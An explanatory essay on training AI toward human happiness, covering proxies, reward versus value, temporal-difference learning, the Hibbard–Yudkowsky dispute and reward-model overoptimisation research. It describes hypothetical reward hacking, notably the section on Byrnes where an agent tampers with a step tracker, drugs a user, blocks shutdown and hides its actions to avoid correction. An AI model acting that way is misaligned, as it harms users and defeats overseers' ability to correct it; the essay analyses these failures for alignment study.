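# Training AI to pursue happiness: proxy goals, fixed representations and learned instrumental values

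## Happiness as a training target: goals, proxies, reward and value

A training process scores an AI system's behaviour and makes small changes to the numbers inside the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For a chess program, the score can come from the rules of the game, which determine who won. Much of what people want from AI systems, including happiness, has no such rules. Designers can't put happiness itself into a training process, so they use something that stands for it and hope that what the system learns carries over to people's actual lives. Whether it does, and how to build the system if it might not, are questions in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend.

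### What a designer could train on

If a designer wants a companion program to leave its users happier, the easiest thing to train on is their faces. In one early proposal, which Yudkowsky recounts in *Happiness maximizer*, AIs would learn to recognise pictures of smiling people and take those pictures as their reward. But happy people do not always smile, and people often smile when they are not happy. Emotion Researcher's *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* lists losing a game, embarrassment and pain among the causes. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) challenge the assumption that one can readily infer a person's emotional state from the face. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and found that the usual study designs miss how differently people convey and interpret emotions in real life, according to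 the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

The designer could instead ask people how happy they are. National statistics offices already do, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, publishes guidance for them. Its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) separates three things that a question about happiness might measure. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life. Affect is how they feel at a particular time. Eudaimonia is the sense that what one does is worthwhile and has meaning. These can differ: someone nursing a sick parent might report a miserable day but a worthwhile life. A system trained on one kind of answer will therefore be fitted to that kind. Results also vary with the order of the questions, people's habits of answering and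 how they use the answer scale, although the OECD reports a research consensus that the data are still meaningful for policy. A yearly survey that works well for a country may still be far too coarse to show which of a companion program's sentences helped.

Ratings are finer-grained, and they are what developers mostly use to turn a language model (a network that learns to predict text) into an assistant. Raters compare candidate replies and pick the one they prefer. Often a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these judgements, and its predictions serve as the score in training. In *Position*, a paper that calls for assistants aimed at long-term wellbeing, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that raters judge at the end of a turn, so the data don't capture regret a week later or effects on people outside the conversation. They define wellbeing broadly, as a person's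 functioning and life outcomes over a longer period. An athlete may be in physical discomfort and full of joy at a personal record, while someone who scrolls through social media over a plate of snacks may enjoy it and know that it does them no good. A designer who took happiness to mean momentary pleasure would count the scrolling as a success.

Researchers can also train a network to predict wellbeing directly, as Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) did for video in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*. Annotators ranked 26,670 clips by pleasantness, and the network learned to give each clip a score that agreed with the rankings. Two frightening clips can therefore get different scores, which a plain positive-or-negative label would not allow. The work was partly meant to improve on watch time, which recommender systems use because it is easy to collect. Content that provokes envy or anger can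 increase watch time. The new score covers the feeling a clip produces but not the viewer's life afterward. The annotators also may not represent the range of human cultures, and Mazeika and colleagues discourage anyone from deploying systems built on the data.

A similar model scores short written scenarios. *Happiness*, a section of a textbook on AI safety, reports some of its scores: −6 for touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger, −4.6 for pulling the lever in a trolley problem so that the train hits one person instead of three, and −7.9 for not pulling it. To extend such a score to everything a system might do, somebody would have to decide how much the pain of studying now counts against happiness later, how much future people count, and how to treat risk. The task would also be enormous, since a single seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments,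 according to a calculation by the psychologist Paul Bloom that the textbook cites.

The remaining, newer candidate is something like a concept of happiness that language models learn from human writing and that researchers can locate inside them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. The result for "happy" is a vector, a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. Activity along it rises when a user reports a daughter's first steps, even though the message does not contain the word "happy". A designer might try to train a system to pursue happiness as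 represented by this vector, but the vector does not specify whose happiness matters or for how long. It tracks whichever emotion is relevant at that place in the text. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, describes such representations as primarily "local". The emotion may belong to a character in a story, so activity along the vector can rise without anyone in the world becoming happier.

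### Goals and their stand-ins

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to bring about, in this case people's happiness. A *proxy* is a measurable or learnable stand-in that usually, but not always, accompanies the intended goal. Smiles, survey answers, approving ratings and activity along a "happy" vector are proxies for happiness.

A proxy's quality depends partly on what the designer wanted it to stand for. If happiness is a feeling of pleasure or enjoyment, a perfect pleasure meter would capture all of it. *Happiness* contrasts this view with the objective goods theory, on which friendship, achievement and knowledge are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. If a designer holds that theory and wants people's lives to go well, even a perfect pleasure meter is still a proxy.

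A *representation* of a goal is the form in which a training process or a system stores it, such as a classifier, a reward model, a vector, or a concept spread through a network. "Proxy" describes how something relates to the intended goal, so one object can be both a proxy and a representation. For example, raters' preferences are a proxy for happiness, and a reward model that has learned those preferences is a representation of them. The reward model can add mistakes that no rater made.

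A *terminal goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it leads to something else. For example, a person who invites a friend over to cheer them up may want the friend's happiness for its own sake. The invitation is then instrumental, and the person would no longer have that reason to invite the friend if the friend preferred a phone call.

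### Where a proxy gets in

The most obvious place for a proxy is the designer's *reward*, the number that a training process gives for what happened at a step. If that number comes from a smile detector, smiles are the proxy for happiness, and training may keep increasing them after happiness has started to fall. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

A proxy can also appear in the goal that the trained system learns, even when the reward is perfect. Suppose the designer gave reward only when a person was truly happy, and everyone the system met in training laughed when they were happy and at no other time. A system that pursued laughter would have collected exactly the same reward as one that pursued happiness, so the rewards alone could not have separated them. Among people who laugh from nerves, the laughter-seeking system may remain competent and go on producing laughter. This is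 called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

The reward function does not by itself determine the learned goal. A system trained with a smile detector could conceivably end up pursuing something closer to happiness than to smiles, if both fit its training equally well. An argument about what a reward function scores highest concerns what the designer specified. Drawing a conclusion about what the system will do also requires a premise about what training on that reward produces.

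### Reward, value and a three-step evening

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, *value* has a narrower meaning than in ethics. The value of a state is the total future reward the system can expect from that state. Later rewards usually count for less because they are multiplied by a number called the discount for each step of delay. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 10 one step away is worth 9 now.

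In a simple example, an agent invites a friend over for the evening, talks with them and tells a joke. The training process gives a reward of 10 when the friend laughs at the joke, and 0 for the invitation and the talk. The agent hasn't yet learned what any of these steps is worth, so all three values start at 0. It then repeats the same evening many times.

One standard way to learn the values is temporal-difference learning. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the simplest version of the rule:

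$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the step the agent has just finished, $s'$ is the step that comes next, $r$ is the reward it received on the way, $\gamma$ is the discount and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each estimate moves. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It compares the old estimate with a slightly better informed one, made a moment later from the reward that arrived and the estimate for the next step. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, the values run like this:

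| | Invite | Talk | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After pass 3 | 1.0125 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| In the long run | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first pass, only the joke's estimate changes. It starts at 0, the reward is 10, and the learning rate of 0.5 moves it halfway, to 5. On the second pass, the talk leads to the joke, which now has a value of 5. Discounted by 0.9, that is 4.5, so the talk's estimate moves halfway from 0 to 4.5, to 2.25. On the third pass, the invitation's estimate rises for the first time, to half of 0.9 × 2.25, or about 1.01. The estimates keep rising toward 10 for the joke, 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the talk and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for the invitation, where the error is zero everywhere.

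The invitation now has a value of 8.1, even though it has never earned any reward. The agent has come to value the steps that led to reward, which we can call *instrumental value learning*, though this is not an established term. The 8.1 is still a prediction that depends on the laughter. If the friend stopped laughing for good, the joke's value would drop from 10 to 5 on the first pass, the talk's value would start to fall on the second, and the invitation's on the third. A designer who saw how well invitations tend to turn out and assigned a reward of 8.1 to the invitation itself would be confusing reward with value.

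Pairing reward with terminal goals and learned value with instrumental ones calls for caution. Reward is part of the training process, and whether an agent's terminal goals match it is an open question for any given system. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, also argues that a similar contrast, between the intrinsic reward of outcomes and the instrumental expected value of actions, is an incomplete account of what humans value. Her example is a woman who has left a religious upbringing behind but still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. Some of the woman's old values survive in how she divides up the options. Somebody likewise chose to divide the three-step evening into an invitation, a talk and a joke, and an agent can only learn values for the pieces it has.

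*Credit assignment* is the part of a learning algorithm that decides which earlier states, actions or thoughts to strengthen after a reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. A Monte Carlo method waits until the evening is over and then updates every step from the reward that followed. After a single pass, it would put the invitation at 4.05, the talk at 4.5 and the joke at 5, which in this example are the same final values as before. An agent with a *world model*, a part that represents how things are and predicts what will happen, could need fewer passes, because it can work out in advance that invitations lead to laughter.

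If the rewarded step comes fifty steps after the invitation, the simple temporal-difference rule needs fifty-one passes before the invitation gains any value, and at a discount of 0.9 its final value is only about 0.05. A discount closer to 1 would raise that value but would not reduce the number of passes. This is why Anderson and colleagues treat long-term wellbeing as a credit-assignment problem. When a conversation spares someone a bad decision, the benefit appears months later, if anyone ever measures it. Approval is immediate and plentiful, so training drifts toward it.

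### Targets and measures of success

People use the word "goal" for two things. *Goal-Directedness*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a goal as a state of the world that an agent tries to achieve. This is a *target state*, such as a friend laughing. *Two Notions of a Goal*, a post on the same forum, contrasts target states with goals as *measures of success*, numbers that the agent maximises, such as how happy the friend is from 0 to 10. According to a later clarification by its author, success here means success from the agent's own perspective, which may differ from that of the people trying to align it.

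Both senses apply to the three-step evening. The reward is the measure that drives the learning, and the laughing friend is what the learned behaviour aims at. This distinction is separate from the one between terminal and instrumental goals, since an agent may aim at a laughing friend for the sake of the laughter or as a way to something else.

A measure ranks every outcome, including outcomes nobody has thought of, and determines which gambles to prefer. On the scale from 0 to 10, a certain 6 is better than a coin toss between 10 and 0, which averages 5. A target alone doesn't determine these rankings or choices. Richard Ngo's essay *On Goal-Models* (2026) gives the example of an artist or architect who keeps moving toward an ideal, but who might find it very hard to score how far a given cathedral falls short of it, or to choose between a chance of one imperfect cathedral and a chance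 of another. Similarly, a rocket locked on a target does not calculate how bad it would be to miss to the left.

The same representation can serve in either role, or in neither. The textbook section *Happiness* describes an "artificial conscience", in which an agent rates each possible action by the reward it is likely to bring and subtracts a penalty if the action's predicted wellbeing falls below a threshold. Above the threshold, the wellbeing score has no effect on the rating. An agent that maximised the same score would always have a reason to look for something that scored higher, including situations unlike any the annotators had rated.

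## The case that a fixed representation of happiness fails under optimisation

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published an early plan for training machines on human happiness. His critics worried that a system good enough at raising a fixed measure of happiness would find ways to raise it without making anyone happier. Later, more precise versions of this worry depend on assumptions that hardly came up in the original dispute.

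### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed giving machines emotions instead of rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought that rules were ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine would search them for loopholes, as a lawyer might. By emotions he meant the values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others as an animal learns. People would first build fairly simple machines that "recognize happiness and unhappiness in human facial expressions, human voices and human body language". They would then "hard-wire the result of this learning as the innate emotional values" of more complex machines, which would be "positively reinforced when we are happy and negatively reinforced when we are unhappy".

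Hibbard's later defenders think critics caricatured this plan, and his wording does cover much more than smiles. He also wanted the machines to learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and he warned against reducing their values to "a single number" such as average happiness. If three people have happiness levels of 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, and it rises to 8.5 if the third person dies. He wanted the machines to be like a mother who values each of her children and gives her energy to the one who needs it. But he didn't explain how to turn that into reinforcement, and since standard reinforcement learning uses one number per step, somebody would still have to decide how to combine different people's happiness into that number.

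Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted the plan in a 2006 draft book chapter and asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the question contradictory because it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He argued that even a simple neural network could learn the difference.

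The two men were talking about different parts of the system. One is its general understanding of the world, which would surely include the difference between a smiley and a face, and the other is the classifier that supplies its reward. If the system pursues whatever the classifier scores highly, knowing what its makers would think of the smileys gives it no reason to stop making them. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, argued that nobody gives the AI its code to review and reject if the code does the wrong thing, because the AI is the code. He also argued that the system can't make molecular smileys early on, so nobody labels one as "not a smile". By the time it can make them, a vast number of smileys outweighs the programmers' frowns.

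The classifier might score a smiley highly because any set of labelled examples fits many concepts, and it may have learned a different one from the one intended. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with a story about an army network trained to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks, though Yudkowsky could not trace the story to its source. The network sorted 100 new photographs perfectly, then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The number of possible concepts is enormous even for small images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Many of these fit the labelled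 examples, so which one the network learns depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others.

According to Yudkowsky, people overlook this because they use their own values to settle the new cases. A smiley seems obviously wrong to someone who wants happy people, but the same person sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. Some new cases need moral argument. A system couldn't learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off life support for a patient with severe brain damage is murder, since nobody there faced that question.

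The counting argument is weaker than its large numbers make it seem, because it applies equally to every image classifier, including those that work well on new photographs. It shows that the labels alone don't determine the right concept, but not how often a given network's inductive bias will lead it to that concept. Hibbard had a fair point that a good recogniser could reject molecular smileys, and networks have become much better at recognition since.

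*Magical Categories* also raises an objection that applies even if the recogniser is perfect, accepting every facial expression that Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. While the system is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix people's faces in permanent smiles and start making copies of them, which the recogniser would correctly accept as smiles. A designer could respond by choosing a target closer to what people want. Yudkowsky describes the usual progression, from smiley faces to pleasure, then to happiness, then to "true happiness". Each new target is an improvement, but it is also harder to build a recogniser for it.

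Hibbard changed the plan in a 2004 paper, which he quoted in the email exchange. In the new version, the system keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognises reinforces that learning. Yudkowsky replied that a system could then mass-produce whatever it counted as people agreeing. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) lists "corrupting the reward generator" among the problems that AI designers have to solve. A system that gets its reward from people's reactions may get reward most easily by changing the people. Hibbard's solution was a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. If today's people are the judges, a system gains nothing by altering tomorrow's people until they approve of everything. It would still need an accurate account of what today's people value,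 which Hibbard wanted it to learn statistically because he thought no set of rules could express it.

### Rewards from the user's life

The idea of getting reward from people's reactions has returned in a more flexible form. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect the next generation of AI agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Experts usually rate an action before anyone has seen its results, and Silver and Sutton object that an agent trained this way can't discover strategies the rater fails to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty, but not from a cook who only reads the recipe. They list exam results, likes, income, and pleasure or pain among the possible signals.

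Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that can change over time, rather than one permanently fixed signal. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. The user's reports of satisfaction would then adjust the combination, which could correct misalignment in the reward. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback at the top and measured signals underneath. A designer who wanted happier users could start with sleep, time spent with friends and reported mood, then adjust the weight of each in response to users' complaints.

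This may not avoid the original problem. Silver and Sutton allow in a footnote that the human feedback may itself count as a single reward function for the whole agent. On that reading, measures such as steps and heartbeats can change, but the user's reported satisfaction remains the fixed goal, as facial expressions were in Hibbard's proposal. Reported satisfaction is also a proxy, and an agent that interacts with its user for years has many ways to influence it.

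*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) describes ways an agent could cheat in the fitness example. Its author, Steven Byrnes, researches alignment for agents of this kind. The agent can raise its reward by taking the user's step tracker and attaching it to a paint shaker. It can also drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or force them into endless cardio training and stop them from turning the agent off. Byrnes says that these examples simplify the proposal, since they ignore the user's power to correct the reward. But he expects correction to stop working as agents get better at planning. Developers today fix such problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. An agent that plans well enough will anticipate the correction and plan around it. It might hide what it is doing until nobody can edit it.

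Byrnes concludes that agents built to this plan would be indifferent to whether people live or die. He exempts today's language models, which he thinks get most of their behaviour from human text. In *Foom & Doom 2* he expects the old failures to return with a different kind of AI, because reward functions are "written in code, not in natural language". Silver and Sutton's reward network makes that contrast a little less sharp, since it could take a user's spoken wish as input, but its output is still a number that the agent can try to raise. How much a user's corrections protect the user depends on whether the agent can interfere with them and whether its training inclines it to do so.

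### Why the top score contains error

All of these examples involve a system that searches many options and takes the one with the highest score. It is possible to describe what goes wrong there without mentioning galaxies. For any option $x$, write

$$\text{score}(x) = \text{intended value}(x) + \text{error}(x)$$

Picking the option with the highest score makes it more likely that the option has a high value, but also that its score includes a large error in its favour. The chosen option's score is therefore too high on average, even if the scorer is unbiased and the score of an option picked at random would be correct on average.

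Imagine a raffle in which the organisers let a judge keep whichever item the judge scores highest. One item is a prize worth 10, and the judge knows exactly what it is worth. The rest are widgets worth 1 each. The judge's scores for widgets are right on average, but they have bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 4. With 10 widgets, the largest error is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the best widget scores about 1 + 4 × 1.54, or roughly 7. More widgets bring larger errors:

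| Widgets | Expected score of the best widget | Chance that a widget beats the prize | Average worth of the item chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 12% | 9.0 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 46% | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | almost 100% | 1.0 |

The judge is no less accurate with 1,000 widgets than with 10, but more widgets mean more chances for one to score very highly by accident. The winning scores keep rising, so the results seem to the judge to be improving, even though the chosen widget is worth 1.

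If the judge were more careful, and their errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 4, a widget would beat the prize in only about one in 300 raffles with 1,000 widgets. It would take around 200,000 widgets, instead of 56, for a widget to have an even chance of winning. A judge who knows that nearly everything on the table is worth about 1 should also mark down a surprising score of 14 before comparing it with the prize. So the raffle mainly shows why scores shouldn't be taken at face value after a wide search.

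Error alone doesn't make a wider search harmful. Suppose the options' true values and the errors in scoring them are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the winner's score is then real value. The highest-scoring of 10 options scores about 2.2 and is worth 1.1, while the highest-scoring of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and is worth 2.3. The wider search doubles the gap between score and worth, but it still finds a better option on average.

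A wider search leaves the chooser worse off only if it finds options whose scores come mostly from error. This happens with widgets because there are no real differences between them. It would also happen with molecular smileys if the classifier gave them high scores, because a powerful system could make enormous numbers of them and they would be worth nothing to anyone. This argument applies to a chooser that takes the option with the top score, and whether trained systems behave that way is a separate question.

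### A sentence as the reward

A text description can serve as a fixed representation of a goal in a very literal way. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They used CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures to turn images and sentences into vectors, so that a picture and its caption point in similar directions. A simulated humanoid moved about, CLIP turned each rendered image into a vector, and the reward was the similarity between that vector and the vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling":

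$$R(s) = \frac{v_{\text{image}(s)} \cdot v_{\text{text}}}{\lVert v_{\text{image}(s)} \rVert \, \lVert v_{\text{text}} \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position without anyone writing a formula for these poses or rating its attempts. It failed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. The researchers blamed the failures on CLIP's known weaknesses, such as poor spatial reasoning and trouble with images that look unrealistic. Larger versions of CLIP gave better rewards. The researchers could also improve the reward by adding a neutral description, such as "a humanoid robot", and discounting differences between images that were unrelated to the change from that description to the goal.

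These results count against the claim that optimising a fixed representation always fails. The humanoid optimised one and often did what the sentence described. But kneeling is a posture, and a picture shows nearly everything about a posture. An actor or a poster might match the sentence "a happy person" as well as someone who is actually happy, and a better CLIP would only match the sentence to the picture more accurately. The failures in the experiments came from a reward too crude to teach the task, but Yudkowsky was worried about a later stage, when a system has become good enough at getting the reward that it can do so without achieving the goal.

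### How far a reward model holds up

To observe those later failures in an experiment, researchers need to know the true value of the system's outputs, which they normally can't measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of a human and treated its scores as the true values. They trained smaller proxy reward models on labels from the gold model, optimised a language model against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

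They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, just like the judge in the raffle. The other method was reinforcement learning, with the proxy's score as the reward. To compare the two, the researchers measured how far each had moved the distribution of replies from where it started. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

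$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of a reply $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is its new probability. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the system favours replies it used to give rarely. For best-of-n it is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.4 for the best of 10 replies and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

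$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold score improves at the start, and $\beta$ is how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking from about 150 replies. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gold score peaked higher with larger proxy models and with proxies trained on more judgements.

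The gold standard was itself a reward model, so strictly speaking the experiment shows one network's scores diverging from another's. Any fault that the two share, such as giving higher scores to confident-sounding replies, would not show up in the curves. If people don't share that preference, the curves would make the proxy look better than it is.

Developers commonly lower a model's reward as it drifts from the original model, as measured by the same KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty made little difference to the best gold score at a given distance. It worked much like stopping training early, although they cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

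*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows mathematically that the KL penalty can fail outright, depending on how common enormous errors in the score are. If one reply in 100 million gets an undeserved score of 10,000, a system that learns to give such replies one time in 100 raises its average score by about 100. Its KL divergence is only about 0.13, less than a tenth of the divergence produced by picking the best of 10 replies. If one reply in a trillion gets an undeserved score of a million, giving such replies one time in 1,000 raises the average score by about 1,000, at a divergence of about 0.02. If the errors continue in this pattern, the system can get ever higher scores with ever less divergence, while its replies are on the whole no better than before.

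With bell-shaped errors, like those in the raffle, huge errors are so rare that the penalty for seeking them outweighs the gain. If the errors are also unrelated to value, relaxing the penalty brings real improvement. Kwa and colleagues looked for enormous errors in existing reward models and found tails consistent with this safer kind. The danger their theorem describes therefore did not show up in the models they tested, though rewards from other sources, such as money or clicks, might have it.

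*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) changes what the penalty measures. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations that an existing, acceptable system encounters. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than that system had achieved. The amount by which a system's actions change can be a poor guide to whether this has happened. A companion program could say almost exactly what it said before, apart from encouraging its user to cancel on friends once a week, and the user might be living a very different life by the end of the year. The paper's method therefore penalises change in the situations the system brings about. It also replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when situations that used to be very rare become more common. In the example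 of the undeserved 10,000, the chi-squared divergence would be about 10,000, while the KL divergence is 0.13.

This kind of penalty protects people by keeping the system close to behaviour that was already acceptable. It is less useful to a designer who wants the system to find new and much better ways of making people happy, because those are also far from the original behaviour.

### What the proxy leaves out

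A proxy can be accurate in everything it measures and still leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The philosopher Sven Neth restates their theorem and criticises part of it in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming).

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Every feature has a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature always uses more of them. The theorem is that if optimisation reaches the state with the highest possible proxy score, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value.

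The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum while some omitted feature is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly frees some resources and doesn't change the proxy, which doesn't include the feature. Using those resources to increase a feature that the proxy does include raises the proxy, so it was not at its maximum.

Neth gives an example with two features, happiness and beauty, which matter equally. If $x$ is happiness and $y$ is beauty, true utility is $x + y$, and the limit on resources is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, with neither feature allowed below zero. Because of the exponents, each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best affordable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so an optimiser maximises happiness alone, starting from 3 of each. One path it could take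 runs like this:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first, the optimiser can use spare resources to increase happiness without reducing beauty. After that, each additional unit of happiness requires a larger loss of beauty than the last. In the final step, the optimiser gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness. Happiness rises throughout, and the optimiser measures it without error, so accurate measurement does not prevent the loss of beauty.

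The theorem shows that the omitted features end up as low as they can go, but it takes a further argument to show that the result is bad, and Neth disputes that argument. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a condition called *compactness*. It ignores the lower limits on features and requires that, for every level of true utility, the set of states that the available resources allow and that reach at least that level is closed and bounded. Moving further and further in any one direction must therefore eventually exceed the resources or bring utility below the level. They proved that the condition holds exactly when, for every proxy and every level of utility, however bad, there is some omitted feature such that, if it can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility to that level or below and keeps it there.

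The weak point is the requirement "able to fall far enough". If the same example starts with 2 each of happiness and beauty, true utility is 4. The optimiser still ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than doing nothing. Compactness holds, but optimising the proxy does no harm because beauty can't fall below zero. Neth also finds compactness too strict a condition, because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Squeezing the example's utilities into a range between 0 and 1, while keeping their order, would make compactness fail, although the optimiser would still drive beauty to zero and miss the best state.

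He suggests two other conditions. *Minimal balance* holds if every best possible state has some omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best state. *Actual balance*, which is stronger, holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves the world worse than it started. The example satisfies actual balance if it starts from 3 of each, since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. If it starts from 2 of each, it satisfies only minimal balance.

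These conditions make the argument more modest and, I think most readers will find, more believable.

The effect of optimising for a fixed representation of happiness also depends heavily on a person's starting point. A companion program that crudely maximises laughter could improve the life of someone lonely and miserable, even if it ignored everything else. It could do more harm to someone who already has a reasonable balance of friends, work and rest, because that person has more to lose.

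Besides compactness, the proof assumes that cutting an omitted feature always frees resources for the measured ones. That is plausible for happiness and beauty if both cost money. It is less plausible for laughter and friendship, since people laugh mostly with their friends, and a program that let its user's friendships weaken might get less laughter. The proof no longer holds where the omitted feature helps to produce the measured one. But this protects friendship only as long as the system has no easier source of laughter, and a capable system would be good at finding one.

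The theorem also covers only the end point of optimisation, not how quickly the omitted features fall or whether a real system would get anywhere near that point. Neth accepts that a proxy can do good in the short run, and compares it to counting publications in a university department. The count may well improve research for a while, before people start flooding journals with variations on the same paper.

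If a fixed proxy eventually fails, an obvious remedy is to keep changing it, as Silver and Sutton propose to do with user feedback. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that one version of this reaches the best state, given compactness. It requires the proxy to always contain the features to which true utility is currently most and least sensitive, and all other features to stay constant. Neth points out that a designer who could measure all that would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies at once helps only with features that at least one of them covers, so it can't help with a feature that nobody can measure.

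Neth's own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", is less demanding. The designer uses the best proxy available, stops when things start to get worse, and looks for a better one. The designer has to be able to tell whether life is getting better or worse, but doesn't have to measure it exactly. The system must also let people stop it, and they must notice the decline in time. If a companion program slowly replaces its user's friends, the user may report being happier every week for a year before anything seems wrong, and by then it may be hard to tell whether the program was the cause.

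## The case for aiming a system at a concept it has already learned

Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard relied on a gap between what the system understands and what its classifier rewards. One response is to drop the classifier and connect the system's motivation directly to its understanding.

This works only if the system has already learned the right concept. A system that deals with people has to predict what they will say and do, and people often talk about whether their lives are going well. Without some grasp of that, it couldn't write a decent eulogy or guess why someone might leave a well-paid job. So a system capable enough to worry about will probably have learned something like the concept of human flourishing, meaning roughly a whole life going well, even if no one set out to teach it. Its designers would then have to find that concept among the things the system already knows, rather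 than define it themselves.

In theory, picking out a concept a system has already learned takes much less information than specifying one from scratch. It takes $2^{65{,}536}$ yes-or-no answers to single out one of the possible ways to sort Yudkowsky's small black-and-white images, but only about 20 to single out one of a million learned concepts. The million is an invented number, and the system must have learned the right concept. But a handful of labels that couldn't define happiness might still be enough to pick it out.

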